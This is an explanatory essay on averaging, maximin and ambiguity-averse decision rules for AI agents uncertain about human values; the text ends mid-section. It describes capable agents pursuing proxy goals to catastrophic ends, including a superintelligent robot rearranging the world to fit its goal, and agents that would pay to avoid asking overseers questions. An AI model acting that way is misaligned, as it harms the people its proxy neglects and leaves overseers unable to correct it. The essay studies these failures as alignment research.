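# Worst-case and ambiguity-averse decision rules for agents uncertain about values

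## What goes wrong when an agent averages over competing ideas of what is good?

Worst-case and ambiguity-averse decision rules are ways of choosing under uncertainty that give special weight to the least favourable possibility. An investor who picks the portfolio that would lose least in a crash is using one, and an engineer who sizes a bridge for the heaviest load it might ever carry is too. Both are uncertain about facts. Philosophers and AI researchers have also asked whether such rules suit an agent that is uncertain about values and must act without knowing which outcomes are good.

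A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Decision theorists usually treat its scale and zero point as arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. A *value hypothesis* is a utility function that might be the one the agent ought to serve, and the agent's *credence* in it is the probability the agent assigns to its being the right one. A *decision rule* selects an option based on the hypotheses and the agent's credences, if it has them. The most familiar rule is *averaging*. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility under each hypothesis by its credence in that hypothesis and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

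### Facts, values and proxies

A doctor can run a trial to learn whether a drug works, but a trial will not help her learn whether her patient would give up a year of life to avoid chronic pain. She has to ask the patient, who may have no settled answer.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates uncertainty about the environment from uncertainty about values in a model of an AI system and its designer. An environment ρ\* fixes how likely each outcome o is under each policy π (a complete way of behaving). A reward function r\* scores the outcomes as the designer would. The agent knows ρ\* but has only a stand-in r̂ for r\*, so it picks the policy that maximises Σ ρ\*(o|π) r̂(o). The designer's expected reward is Σ ρ\*(o|π) r\*(o). Better knowledge of the environment helps the agent raise the first sum, but the second may fall as it does.

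A stand-in of this sort is a *proxy*. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and universities use citation counts as a proxy for good research, because they cannot measure either goal directly. When hard optimisation of a proxy causes a loss of true value, that is a *Goodhart failure*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and limited resources confine the agent to points where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. Nobody can measure beauty, so the proxy is x alone. If the world starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, maximising the proxy moves it to about (4.25, 0), where true utility is only 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), maximising the proxy leads to the same point but raises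 true utility slightly, so a bad proxy does not always do net harm. Earlier formal work, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reviews, found that whether the law holds depends on how thick the tails of the true goal are compared with those of the proxy's error, that is, on how likely each is to take extreme values.

How much goes wrong also depends on how capable the agent is. Marklund and colleagues observe that most cases in the earlier literature were harmless. They prove that, under stated conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed proxy for outcomes tends towards catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour in the same setting is safe. In their example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an equally arbitrary goal would do everything in its power to rearrange the world to fit that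 goal.

### Three hypotheses and four options

An obvious remedy for relying on a single proxy is to have the agent average over several value hypotheses. In the example below, u1 and u2 represent two versions of what the designers probably want, and u3 represents a less likely version that counts something the other two leave out. The *status quo*, which is what happens if the agent shuts down or does nothing, scores zero under every hypothesis. The other numbers are gains and losses relative to it, on a scale that all three hypotheses share.

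| Option | u1 (credence 0.45) | u2 (credence 0.45) | u3 (credence 0.10) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 0 | 6.75 | 0 |

An agent that averages picks A. It gives u3 a weight of one tenth, so the loss of 20 counts as 2 points, which is less than the weighted gain of 9 points under the other two hypotheses. If u3 is the right hypothesis, the agent has done serious damage that it foresaw and accepted as a risk. *Maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest utility across the hypotheses is highest, leads to B, the only option that is better than the status quo under all three.

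If u1 and u2 stay equally likely while the credence in u3 grows, the averaging agent chooses A until that credence reaches one in nine (about 0.11), then C until it passes seven in nine, and then B. So the agent chooses B, the option that is acceptable to everyone, only when it is already fairly sure of u3.

### A rate of exchange, not a share

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski gave the best-known argument that this is a general weakness of averaging. He wrote the post partly to retract his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning, which represents uncertainty by probabilities and updates them on evidence, defeats at least one form of Goodhart's law. He starts from the intuition that if a roughly correct utility function is unsafe to optimise hard, a weighted sum of such functions should worry us too, since the sum is another roughly correct function. The sum may withstand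 more optimisation before it fails, but that is a difference of degree.

Under averaging, a credence of 0.10 in u3 sets the rate at which the agent trades u3 against the other hypotheses, but does not guarantee u3 a tenth of the result. The agent will give up a point under u3 for anything more than a ninth of a point under both u1 and u2, and it will keep trading at that rate for as long as the options allow. Demski gives the example of an agent with credence 0.5 in a function that counts paperclips and 0.5 in one that counts staples. Averaging does not require this agent to fill half the universe with each. The agent might look for an object that serves as both, but if that object takes more than twice as much material as a plain paperclip or a plain staple, the agent will do better on average by making only paperclips or only staples.

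Demski suggests, as a first pass, that an averaging agent is sure to give the true utility function some consideration only if its credence in that function is above one half. He gives no proof, but the arithmetic is short. Put every utility function on a scale from 0 to 1, and let w be the credence in the true one. An option that scores 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others has an average of 1 − w. An option with the opposite scores has an average of w. When w is below one half, 1 − w is larger, so an agent choosing between the two takes the option that is worst by the true function. When w is above one half and some option scores 1 under the true function, the agent's choice must average at least w, so it must score at least 2 − 1/w under the true function. For w = 0.6, that is one third. This guarantee is modest, and few designers could hope for a credence of 0.6 in exactly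 the right function.

Demski grants that the worst case is probably too pessimistic. Hypotheses earn high credence by matching human judgements or behaviour, so the plausible ones should overlap a good deal with the true one. One commenter on the post raised a related objection: if even one plausible hypothesis scores a plan very badly, the agent has a strong reason to stop and ask its overseer. Demski replied that an agent will give up only so much for more information. Once it has asked every question worth asking, it is left with hypotheses it cannot tell apart, and it optimises their average as hard as it can. He also expects options like A to turn up, because the remaining hypotheses agree about familiar plans, on which people have given feedback, but disagree about strange ones. Strange plans far outnumber familiar ones, so a powerful search for the highest average will tend to end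 at a strange plan to which several hypotheses give extraordinary scores, high enough to outweigh a low score from another.

### Armstrong's reply

Stuart Armstrong, whose defence of averaging had prompted Demski's post, replied in the comments that the one-half threshold is right only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. He argued that if human values are fragile, so that losing one key variable makes true utility fall steeply, an averaging agent that knows this will give up other things to protect that variable, and the loss will probably be limited. In the table, a steeper fall would make the entry for A under u3 more negative. At −22.5, A's average falls to 6.75, equal to C's, and below that the agent no longer chooses A. Armstrong's earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, works out a fuller case in which an agent averages over many guesses about which variables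 people care about and still behaves cautiously, because it knows that utility depends on the lowest of them.

Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed, but he preferred to base it on how the agent learns rather than on resources. Hypotheses that generalise from the same data should agree on a lot, which makes it hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing another. He added that this did not seem quite helpful enough, and the discussion ended there. Armstrong's condition works where it holds, but the agent's hypotheses must already include the steep fall, at about the right size. An agent that assigns −20 where the true value is −200 will still choose A.

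Another defence accepts the sacrifice. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong 2019) describes a robot that earns one point per turn either for standing on the left square or for standing on the right one. It has credence 0.501 in the left and 0.499 in the right, and no way to learn more, so it goes left and stays there forever. Although this looks unfair to the right-hand hypothesis, someone who cares only about the right square would want the robot to commit to a side if they knew beforehand only that it would lean slightly one way, with even chances as to which. From that position, committing is a fair lottery between the squares, and it avoids the turns a robot would waste in the middle by shuttling between them.

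Armstrong says the lottery stops being fair when the true function repeatedly gets a low credence. This may happen because learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses, while the things people value are complicated. If that is why u3 has a credence of 0.10, people who care about u3 never had a fair chance. Armstrong also notes an extreme version, in which the true function is not among the candidates at all.

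### When the right answer is not on the list

The assumption that the right hypothesis is on the agent's list is called *realizability*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) states it for beliefs about the world, where it means that the agent's starting beliefs give the true environment at least some probability. Without realizability, a Bayesian agent keeps one guarantee, which is that its predictions never do worse than those of any hypothesis h on its list by more than log(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the credence it gave h at the start. But its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its stated probabilities may not match how often things happen. The proofs that AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal Bayesian agent, *acts* well all assume realizability.

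The assumption is harder to defend for values, since a true utility function may not exist, and Demski doubts that it does. Armstrong conceded in their exchange that his approach needs realizability. He said he gets it by construction, because he defines the correct preferences as the output of a fixed procedure. The set of candidates must then be massive enough that nobody fears having missed one. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, took a view closer to Demski's in *AISC team report* (2023). They wrote that averaging would give the best available choice if the agent had ideal beliefs, but that starting credences are notoriously hard to specify, and the actions that look best are usually far from those for which designers have data about true value.

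### What caution might cost

None of this shows that an agent has to sacrifice u3. Demski pointed out that other rules exist. A cautious rule will choose B from the table. But cautious rules can also go wrong, in ways that averaging mostly avoids.

One problem with maximin is that it can make an agent refuse to act. If every option except the status quo scores below zero under even one hypothesis in the table, the agent will do nothing. Doing nothing is often safe, but it is no use to anyone. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent that is responsible for an energy grid's software but never touches it leaves the operator no better or worse off than before.

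The choice also depends on which value hypotheses the rule considers. Without u3, maximin picks A, just as averaging did. A cautious rule may need somewhat less than full realizability. A commenter on Demski's post observed that the true preferences can be missing from the set without harm, as long as every option they would veto is also vetoed by some hypothesis in the set. It is unclear whether a designer could ever check this.

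Choosing B over A also makes the agent less useful. It gives up 6 points in the nine cases out of ten where u1 or u2 is right and saves 21 in the tenth, so on average it is 3.3 points worse off. Maximin would still favour B if the average loss were much larger, because the rule ignores how likely u3 is and how much is lost under the other hypotheses. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021) describes an extreme case in which one of the variables that might be essential has already fallen below its safe level. An agent that maximises the minimum would then give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of restoring that variable.

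## Why treat unknown odds differently from known ones?

In the table, the averaging agent chose A because its credence in u3 was 0.10. At 0.12 it would have chosen C. If the agent's evidence cannot separate 0.10 from 0.12, it has no good reason to choose one over the other, and averaging does not reveal this. Maximin avoids the problem only by ignoring all credences, including well-founded ones. Economists have developed a rule that lets an agent use rough credences without treating them as exact. The rule came out of an old dispute about whether probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty.

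In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known or calculable, from uncertainty, where they are neither. Economists now call this kind of uncertainty *Knightian uncertainty* or *ambiguity*, meaning that the agent has no single justified probability. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives the example of a 70-year-old smoker who looks up his ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites. The answers range from 25 to 53 per cent. He could average them, but he would need to know how much weight each website deserves.

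The standard reply comes from Leonard Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain plausible axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some probability. On this view, the smoker should settle on a probability even if nobody can tell him what it is. Gilboa and Marinacci object that the proof doesn't help him choose one, and they don't think it is rational to base an important decision on an arbitrary probability.

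### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg turned the dispute into a test in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each bet below pays the same prize if the ball has a winning colour.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
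| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people choose a bet on red over a bet on black, and most choose a bet on "black or yellow" over a bet on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with known odds, and Gilboa and Marinacci report that many experiments have confirmed this pattern.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Choosing Red over Black means that r > b. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means that b + y > r + y, and cancelling y leaves b > r, a contradiction. Risk aversion cannot explain the choices, because every bet has the same two outcomes, the prize or nothing. The choices violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that a preference between two bets should not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. The two pairs of bets differ only in what happens on yellow,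 which loses both bets in the first pair and wins both in the second.

A set of probabilities does fit these choices. Let r be 1/3 and let b be anything from 0 to 2/3, with y making up the rest. If people judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning, they take Red over Black (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3). They need not take the extremes seriously. If b ranges only from 0.30 to 0.36, the lowest chance is still higher for Red than for Black (0.33 against 0.30), and higher for "black or yellow" than for "red or yellow" (0.67 against 0.64).

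A Bayesian might object that nothing about the urn favours black over yellow, so b should be 1/3 and it is a mistake to treat unknown odds differently. Gilboa and Marinacci accept that this answer is natural for the urn, but they think the example is misleading because real problems rarely have such symmetry. An investor who wonders whether the planet will warm by four degrees cannot assume even odds, since she would have as much reason to assume even odds for five degrees. Value hypotheses have the same problem. If a designer splits u3 into two slightly different hypotheses and gives every hypothesis an equal share of credence, u3's total credence goes up, though nobody has learned anything.

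People are not always averse to ambiguity, however. In a version with two urns, one with known and one with unknown contents, people tend to bet on the known urn when there are two colours. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, notes that they tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours. If that preference is reasonable, a rule that always treats ambiguity as bad cannot fully describe rational choice.

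### The rule and its axioms

*Maxmin expected utility* is the rule of choosing the option whose expected utility is highest under the least favourable probability distribution in a set. For an option f that leads to outcome f(s) in state s, its value is

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where C is the set of distributions and u is the agent's utility function. If C has one member, this is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every distribution, V(f) is the utility of the worst outcome, and the rule becomes maximin.

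Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which patterns of choice the rule describes. In their setting, an option may pay out in lottery tickets with known odds, so an agent can mix two options by tossing a coin between them. They assume the usual conditions: the agent can rank any two options, its rankings are transitive and continuous, it prefers an option that is better in every state, and it is not indifferent among all options. They add two conditions that together replace the standard independence axiom.

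Under ordinary independence, an agent that prefers f to g must still prefer f when both are mixed with any third option in the same proportion. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, shows why someone might refuse. Suppose you prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a fair coin will decide whether you keep your bet or swap it for a bet on yellow. If you start with red, your chance of winning is now somewhere between 1/6 and 1/2. If you start with black, it is exactly 1/3, because the black and yellow balls always total 60. Mixing in the bet on yellow removes the ambiguity from the black bet and adds some to the red bet, so it is not surprising that your preference reverses.

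Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option is constant, paying the same in every state, a condition called *certainty-independence*. A constant option pays no more in bad states than in good ones, so mixing it into the other two options should not change their ranking. Under the maxmin formula it never does, because mixing shrinks both values by the same factor and adds the same amount to each.

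The other condition is *uncertainty aversion*. If the agent is indifferent between f and g, it must find a mixture of them at least as good as either. In the urn example, a bet on Black or on Yellow could have no chance of winning, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance whatever the urn contains. The axiom lets the agent be indifferent to this hedge but not dislike it.

By the theorem, an agent meets all these conditions exactly when the formula above represents its choices for some utility function and some closed, convex set C. (A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members.) C is unique, so an observer could in principle recover it from enough of the agent's choices.

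The axioms look much milder than the rule they lead to, which can seem paranoid. Gilboa and Marinacci explain this by noting that C need not be the set of probabilities the evidence allows, because it reflects the agent's taste for caution as well as its information. Ghirardato and Marinacci show that, of two agents with the same utilities, the more ambiguity-averse one has the larger set. Hill uses the point to answer a common objection. If C for an urn of unknown contents includes every possible mix, a bet on black from that urn looks worse than a bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white. That is absurdly cautious, but the agent need not use so wide a set. If C instead puts the probability of black between 0.4 and 0.6, the unknown urn is clearly the better bet.

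A drawback of this defence is that if C mixes evidence with taste, an agent cannot report its set as a statement of belief alone. Hill worries about this for climate policy, where scientists are supposed to supply the beliefs and the public the values. The theorem also doesn't determine which set to adopt, which is the complaint Gilboa and Marinacci made about Savage. Critics of certainty-independence have also asked why an agent's caution should be the same whether the sure thing makes up one per cent of a mixture or ninety-nine. Relaxing that axiom leads to milder rules. A later section covers these rules and smooth ambiguity aversion, which weighs up the distributions instead of taking the worst.

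### Credences as a range

To use the rule for values, let the "state" be which value hypothesis is right. The set of probabilities becomes a set W of possible credences, and an option a has the value

V(a) = min over w in W of Σ wᵢ uᵢ(a).

This is the lowest average that a can have under any credences in the set, so we can call it the *guaranteed average*. Like averaging, the formula adds up points from different hypotheses, so it needs a common scale. The next section examines that assumption.

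Suppose the agent can say only that its credence in u3 is between 0.05 and 0.30, with the rest split evenly between u1 and u2. Every option except the status quo does worse as u3 becomes more likely, so each has its lowest average when the credence in u3 is 0.30. A's lowest average is 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 1.

| Option | Credence in u3 exactly 0.10 | Credence in u3 from 0.05 to 0.30 | All possible credences |
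|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | **7** | 1 | −20 |
| B | 3.7 | 3.1 | **1** |
| C | 6.75 | **5.25** | 0 |

With the range of credences, the agent chooses C, which avoids the possible loss of 20 under u3 and gives up less than B would. If the range is widened to include all credences, the rule becomes maximin again and the agent chooses B.

Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, call a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set. By that test C beats B, since its average is higher across the whole range. The test cannot rank A against C, the choice that matters most, because A is better at 0.05 (8.5 to 7.1) and worse at 0.30 (1 to 5.25). The agent needs a further rule for such cases. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the rule must be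 maxmin expected utility if the agent follows the test wherever it gives a ranking, and otherwise prefers a sure outcome to any option that is not at least as good under every distribution. The proof will not persuade someone who finds that preference for sure outcomes arbitrary.

So far, the range has led to the same choice as a single pessimistic credence, since an averaging agent with a credence of 0.30 in u3 would also choose C. The two rules can choose differently when the worst-case credences differ between options. Suppose the agent is also unsure how to split the remaining credence between u1 and u2, and allows any split. C scores 12 under u1 but only 3 under u2, so its guaranteed average falls to 0.70 × 3 = 2.1. B scores 4 under both, so its guaranteed average stays at 3.1, and the worst-case rule selects B.

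If we add a mirror image of C, which scores 3 under u1, 12 under u2 and 0 under u3, the cautious agent has a reason to toss a coin. The mirror image's guaranteed average is also 2.1, but a fair coin toss between it and C scores an average of 7.5 under both u1 and u2. This raises the guaranteed average to 5.25, higher than any other option's. The coin helps because it hedges between u1 and u2, whose relative odds the agent doesn't know. An averaging agent never has a reason to toss a coin, since a mixture cannot have a higher average than the better of its options.

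### Refused bets and reckless ones

Nate Soares, in *Knightian uncertainty*, argues that the rule fails to deliver the caution that makes it attractive. One of his complaints is that the agent passes up money by turning down bets. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another costs the same and pays $1.10 on tails. In the worst case, each bet loses 6 cents on average, so an agent using the rule refuses both, although together they would earn it 10 cents for certain. An agent that averages over the possible chances always takes at least one.

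The refuser can answer that it would accept the two bets as a pair. It loses money only if it considers each bet alone, without expecting the other. Economists have used this behaviour to model markets. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a model by Dow and Werlang in which an asset pays 1 or −1 and the chance of 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case, buying and selling the asset each have an expected value of −0.2, so traders do neither. This may explain why trading falls in uncertain times, but it does not show that traders are wise to stay out of the market.

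Soares's harder case uses a wider set of credences. A tennis match is over, and you have a logical formula that is true if and only if one of the players, Anabel, won. You haven't yet worked out whether it is true, so you think your credence ought to be either 0 or 1. If your set contains both, you will refuse a bet at a billion to one, even if you can choose which player to back. Hill's reply about the urn works here too, since an agent whose set runs from 0.01 to 0.99 would accept any odds better than 99 to 1. But the agent's choices then depend heavily on the edges of the set, and an agent that is uncertain about values has very little basis for setting them.

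His Game of Drawers is aimed at bets the agent accepts. You face one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (average $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (average $5) | gain $10 |

Suppose it is ambiguous which box you face, but the odds inside each drawer are known. Drawer A then guarantees an average of at least $3 and drawer B at least $2. An agent that follows the rule and counts dollars as utility therefore opens drawer A, and 99 times in 100 it loses $1,000. An averaging agent would open A only if it were more than five-sixths sure it faced box 1. Soares concludes that the rule splits uncertainty into two kinds, treating one too defensively and the other as recklessly as any Bayesian would.

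This objection is right that the rule protects an agent against having the wrong probabilities but not against bad luck. The same holds when the uncertainty is about values. Suppose an option has a 99 per cent chance of scoring −1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of scoring 99,600, whichever hypothesis is correct. Its average is 6 under all three hypotheses, so the agent prefers it to C, at 5.25. An agent can therefore guard carefully against being wrong about what is good and still accept a gamble that almost always ends in disaster under every hypothesis.

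Soares's own remedy is to put caution into the utilities. He would rather have $100 for certain than a bet with a slightly higher average and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $898, because the loss would hurt more than the extra dollars would help. If the same numbers were utilities, he would take the bet, since they would already account for that hurt. This works for the drawers, because anyone who dreads losing $1,000 can give that loss a lower utility. It works less well for u3, because a steeper penalty for A helps only if somebody already knows how bad A might be. The same problem limited Armstrong's defence of averaging.

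Soares also objects that the rule forces an agent to act as if nature were certain to turn against it, whatever the evidence. This is true only of a set that contains every credence, because evidence cannot shift a credence of 0 or 1. Suppose the agent asks its overseer a question and gets an answer that is twice as likely if u1 or u2 is right as if u3 is. Updating both ends of its credence range for u3 by Bayes' rule turns 0.05–0.30 into roughly 0.03–0.18. A second answer of the same strength lowers the top to just under 0.10, and with the rest still split evenly, the agent now chooses A. An averaging agent would have needed less evidence to make that choice.

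### Changing plans after the news

These rules also cause problems when agents learn. Hill describes the rules' behaviour over time as the main point of dispute between Bayesians and their critics, and he lists a 2009 critique by Al-Najjar and Weinstein among the arguments that every departure from Bayesian choice is irrational.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) gives an example equivalent to Ellsberg's urn. Before the draw, the agent chooses "black or yellow", which has a guaranteed chance of 2/3, over "red or yellow", which has a guaranteed chance of 1/3. Someone then looks at the ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, both bets have won. If it is not, the agent updates every probability in its set. The chance of red becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + b), where b is the chance of black before the announcement.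 This runs from 1/3, if all 60 unknown balls are black, to 1, if none are. The guaranteed chance is now 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 0 for "black or yellow", so the agent wants to swap bets, as it knew beforehand it would in this case. Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*.

An agent that foresees the swap has a reason to avoid the news. If it hears nothing, it keeps "black or yellow" and its guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning. If it hears the announcement and swaps, it will win exactly when the ball is red or yellow, which has a guaranteed chance of 1/3. It will therefore give up anything less than a third of the prize's value to prevent the announcement. An averaging agent would never give up anything to avoid free information that it could ignore.

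If we replace the colours with hypotheses about values, the announcement might be an overseer's answer to the question "Is the third hypothesis correct?". An agent in this position would give something up to avoid asking. This is undesirable in a system that designers have made uncertain about values partly so that it will ask.

The coin toss in the running example leads to a similar reversal, even though the agent learns nothing new about values. Before the toss, the agent values it at 5.25 and prefers it to every other option. If the coin then picks C, which is worth 2.1, the agent would rather have B, which is worth 3.1.

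### Ways to keep a plan

One remedy is to choose a plan in advance and stick to it. In the urn, the plan "keep black or yellow whatever you hear" guarantees 2/3, so the announcement does no harm. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) studies a maxmin agent that fixes beforehand what it will do after each possible signal and judges the whole plan by the starting probability that is worst for it. Whitmeyer proves that when someone picks the signals to help this agent, it is no longer averse to information. It gains from every increase, up to the point where more would make no difference, and each equal increase helps no more than the one before. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes carry out a choice it would no longer make if it started afresh, such as keeping "black or yellow" after hearing that the ball is not yellow, so an agent that can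 rewrite its plans would need some reason to stick to the original.

A different update rule can keep the agent consistent. Gilboa and Marinacci describe an approach by Hanany and Klibanoff in which the agent updates only some of its probability distributions, and its earlier choice determines which. In the urn example, it could drop the distributions on which black is less likely than red, and it would then keep its bet. Infra-Bayesian reasoning, covered in a later section, also secures consistency through its update rule.

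*Maximum likelihood updating* keeps only the probabilities that made the news most likely. After "not yellow", this leaves just the case where all 60 unknown balls are black, so the agent doesn't want to swap. But the agent started out completely ignorant of how many of the 60 were black, and after hearing about one ball it is certain that all of them are.

In 2003, Epstein and Schneider proposed starting instead with a set of probability distributions that cannot produce reversals. If each distribution is treated as one expert's view, the set is *rectangular* when it contains every view that combines one expert's odds on what the news will be with possibly different experts' opinions about what would follow from each piece of news. Epstein and Schneider proved that a maxmin agent that updates every distribution by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular.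 Bastianello and colleagues show how to enlarge any set until it is rectangular, and they argue that a cautious decision maker should do so.

In the urn, the enlargement adds an expert who is certain that the ball is red, although everyone knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are. This new expert combines the beliefs of two original ones. The first thinks there are no yellow balls and is therefore sure that the announcement will be "not yellow". The second thinks there are no black balls and so believes that "not yellow" would mean red. With the new expert in the set, "black or yellow" has a guaranteed chance of 0, so the agent takes "red or yellow" from the start and never wants to swap. The agent is consistent, but it has given up one of the choices the theory set out to defend. Worse, it now ranks plain Red, with a guaranteed chance of 1/9, above "black or yellow", even though all the original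 experts agree that the true chances are 1/3 and 2/3 respectively.

The damage is smaller when the original set is narrower. If the chance of black is between 0.23 and 0.43, the enlarged set puts the chance of red between about 0.25 and 0.45, and the agent still prefers "black or yellow" to Red. The agent must also know in advance what kinds of announcement it might get, because a set that is rectangular for one may not be for another. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, whom Bastianello and colleagues quote, doubt that consistency is this desirable and would require it only for choices that ambiguity does not affect.

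Hill replies to the critics that weaknesses over time must be weighed against the benefit of letting the quality of evidence affect choice, and he notes that some theorists think the benefit is larger. For an agent that is uncertain about values, the balance depends a good deal on how it will be used. An agent that makes one decision and learns nothing afterwards will never face a reversal. But if the agent will spend months questioning its overseers, its designers have to decide beforehand whether to bind it to a plan or widen its set of probabilities, which requires guessing what it will ask.

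## What does maximising the minimum over utility functions guarantee?

Designers who cannot defend even a rough range of credences can drop credences altogether. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed doing so to build an AI with little impact on the world, one that would not be bad for any utility function its designers consider possible. She calls the rule minimax, though it is the rule described here as maximin. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

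min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π],

where V is the hypothesis set, X is the outcome and O is the information that the designers program into the agent at the start. Taylor also sets the zero point of every function so that the status quo has an expected score of zero:

E[v(X) | O; shut down] = 0 for every v in V.

The agent can always shut down, and the lowest score for shutting down is 0, so the lowest score of the policy it chooses must be at least 0. The chosen policy's expected score is therefore at least as high as that of shutting down under every function in V. In the running table, this rules out A, which scores −20 under u3, and the agent picks B.

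*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* describes worst-case guarantees as claims that begin with "for all" and contrasts them with the Bayesian habit of trying to do well on average. Taylor's guarantee holds for each function in V separately, so nobody has to agree on how likely each one is, but the designers still have to choose V. A commenter on the essay doubted that such guarantees gain much, since describing the right class of adversaries may be about as hard as describing the right class of utility functions to be uncertain over. If V contains both a function and its exact opposite, the agent may be unable to do anything except shut down, a problem the next section discusses.

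### A common zero and a common scale

The zero point and scale of a utility function are arbitrary, so Taylor describes V as a set of *representatives*, one for each set of preferences. The option maximin chooses can depend on which representatives the designers pick. Here is the running table with 30 added to every u3 score.

| Option | u1 | u2 | u3 + 30 | Lowest | Lowest before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
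| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** | −20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 31 | 4 | **1** |
| C | 12 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Someone who cares only about u3 still likes B best and A least. But maximin now picks A, because the u3 scores are too high to affect any option's minimum. Averaging avoids this problem because, with a credence of 0.10 in u3, the extra 30 points raise every option's average by 3 and leave the ranking unchanged.

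Taylor's convention fixes this. It requires the status quo to score zero under u3, so the designers have to remove the added 30 points before the agent compares anything.

The convention leaves the scale open. Suppose one option scores 4 under v1 and 1 under v2, written (4, 1), and another scores (2, 2). Maximin picks the second. If we triple v2, the options become (4, 3) and (2, 6), and maximin picks the first. Averaging with even credences switches the other way. It prefers the first option before the tripling, by 2.5 to 2, and the second afterwards, by 4 to 3.5. Tripling a function makes an averaging agent care more about it, but a maximin agent pays less attention to that function's gains, because they are less likely to be the lowest score, and more attention to its losses.

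The guarantee does not depend on scale, since multiplying a utility function by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss. The choice of B in the running table does not depend on scale either, because B is the only option that scores above zero under all three hypotheses. Scale matters when several options beat the status quo under every hypothesis and the agent has to decide how to share out the gains. A later section covers philosophers' proposals for setting a common scale.

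Developers who train language models face the same difficulty with *reward models*, neural networks that learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ for a prompt x is σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference matters, so adding 30 to the reward of every answer to a prompt fits the data equally well. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that if several reward models have different constants added, taking their minimum is meaningless. Its remedy is a small penalty on the square of the summed rewards in each pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. The data do determine the scale, because doubling every reward would change the predicted probabilities. But that scale reflects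 how consistently people prefer one answer to another, which may not be how much the difference matters to them.

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method closer to Taylor's. It keeps every reward model that explains people's choices nearly as well as the best one, and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these. The paper calls a *reference policy*, a known policy to compare against, essential to this method. People's choices can show how much better one policy is than another, but not how good either is on its own. The reference policy has the same role as shutting down in Taylor's rule.

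### Money as a yardstick

Economists can avoid choosing a zero and scale when every utility function in the set values money. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) gives the example of a woman considering an even chance of $0 or $10,000. She is unsure how averse to risk she is, so she thinks the gamble could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 in cash. Because she is cautious, she will pay at most $3,500.

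A gamble's *certainty equivalent* under a utility function v is the amount of cash c for which v(c) equals the gamble's expected utility under v. The cautious woman values a gamble by its lowest certainty equivalent across her set of functions, instead of its lowest expected utility. Adding a constant to v or tripling it changes both sides of the equation in the same way, so c does not change.

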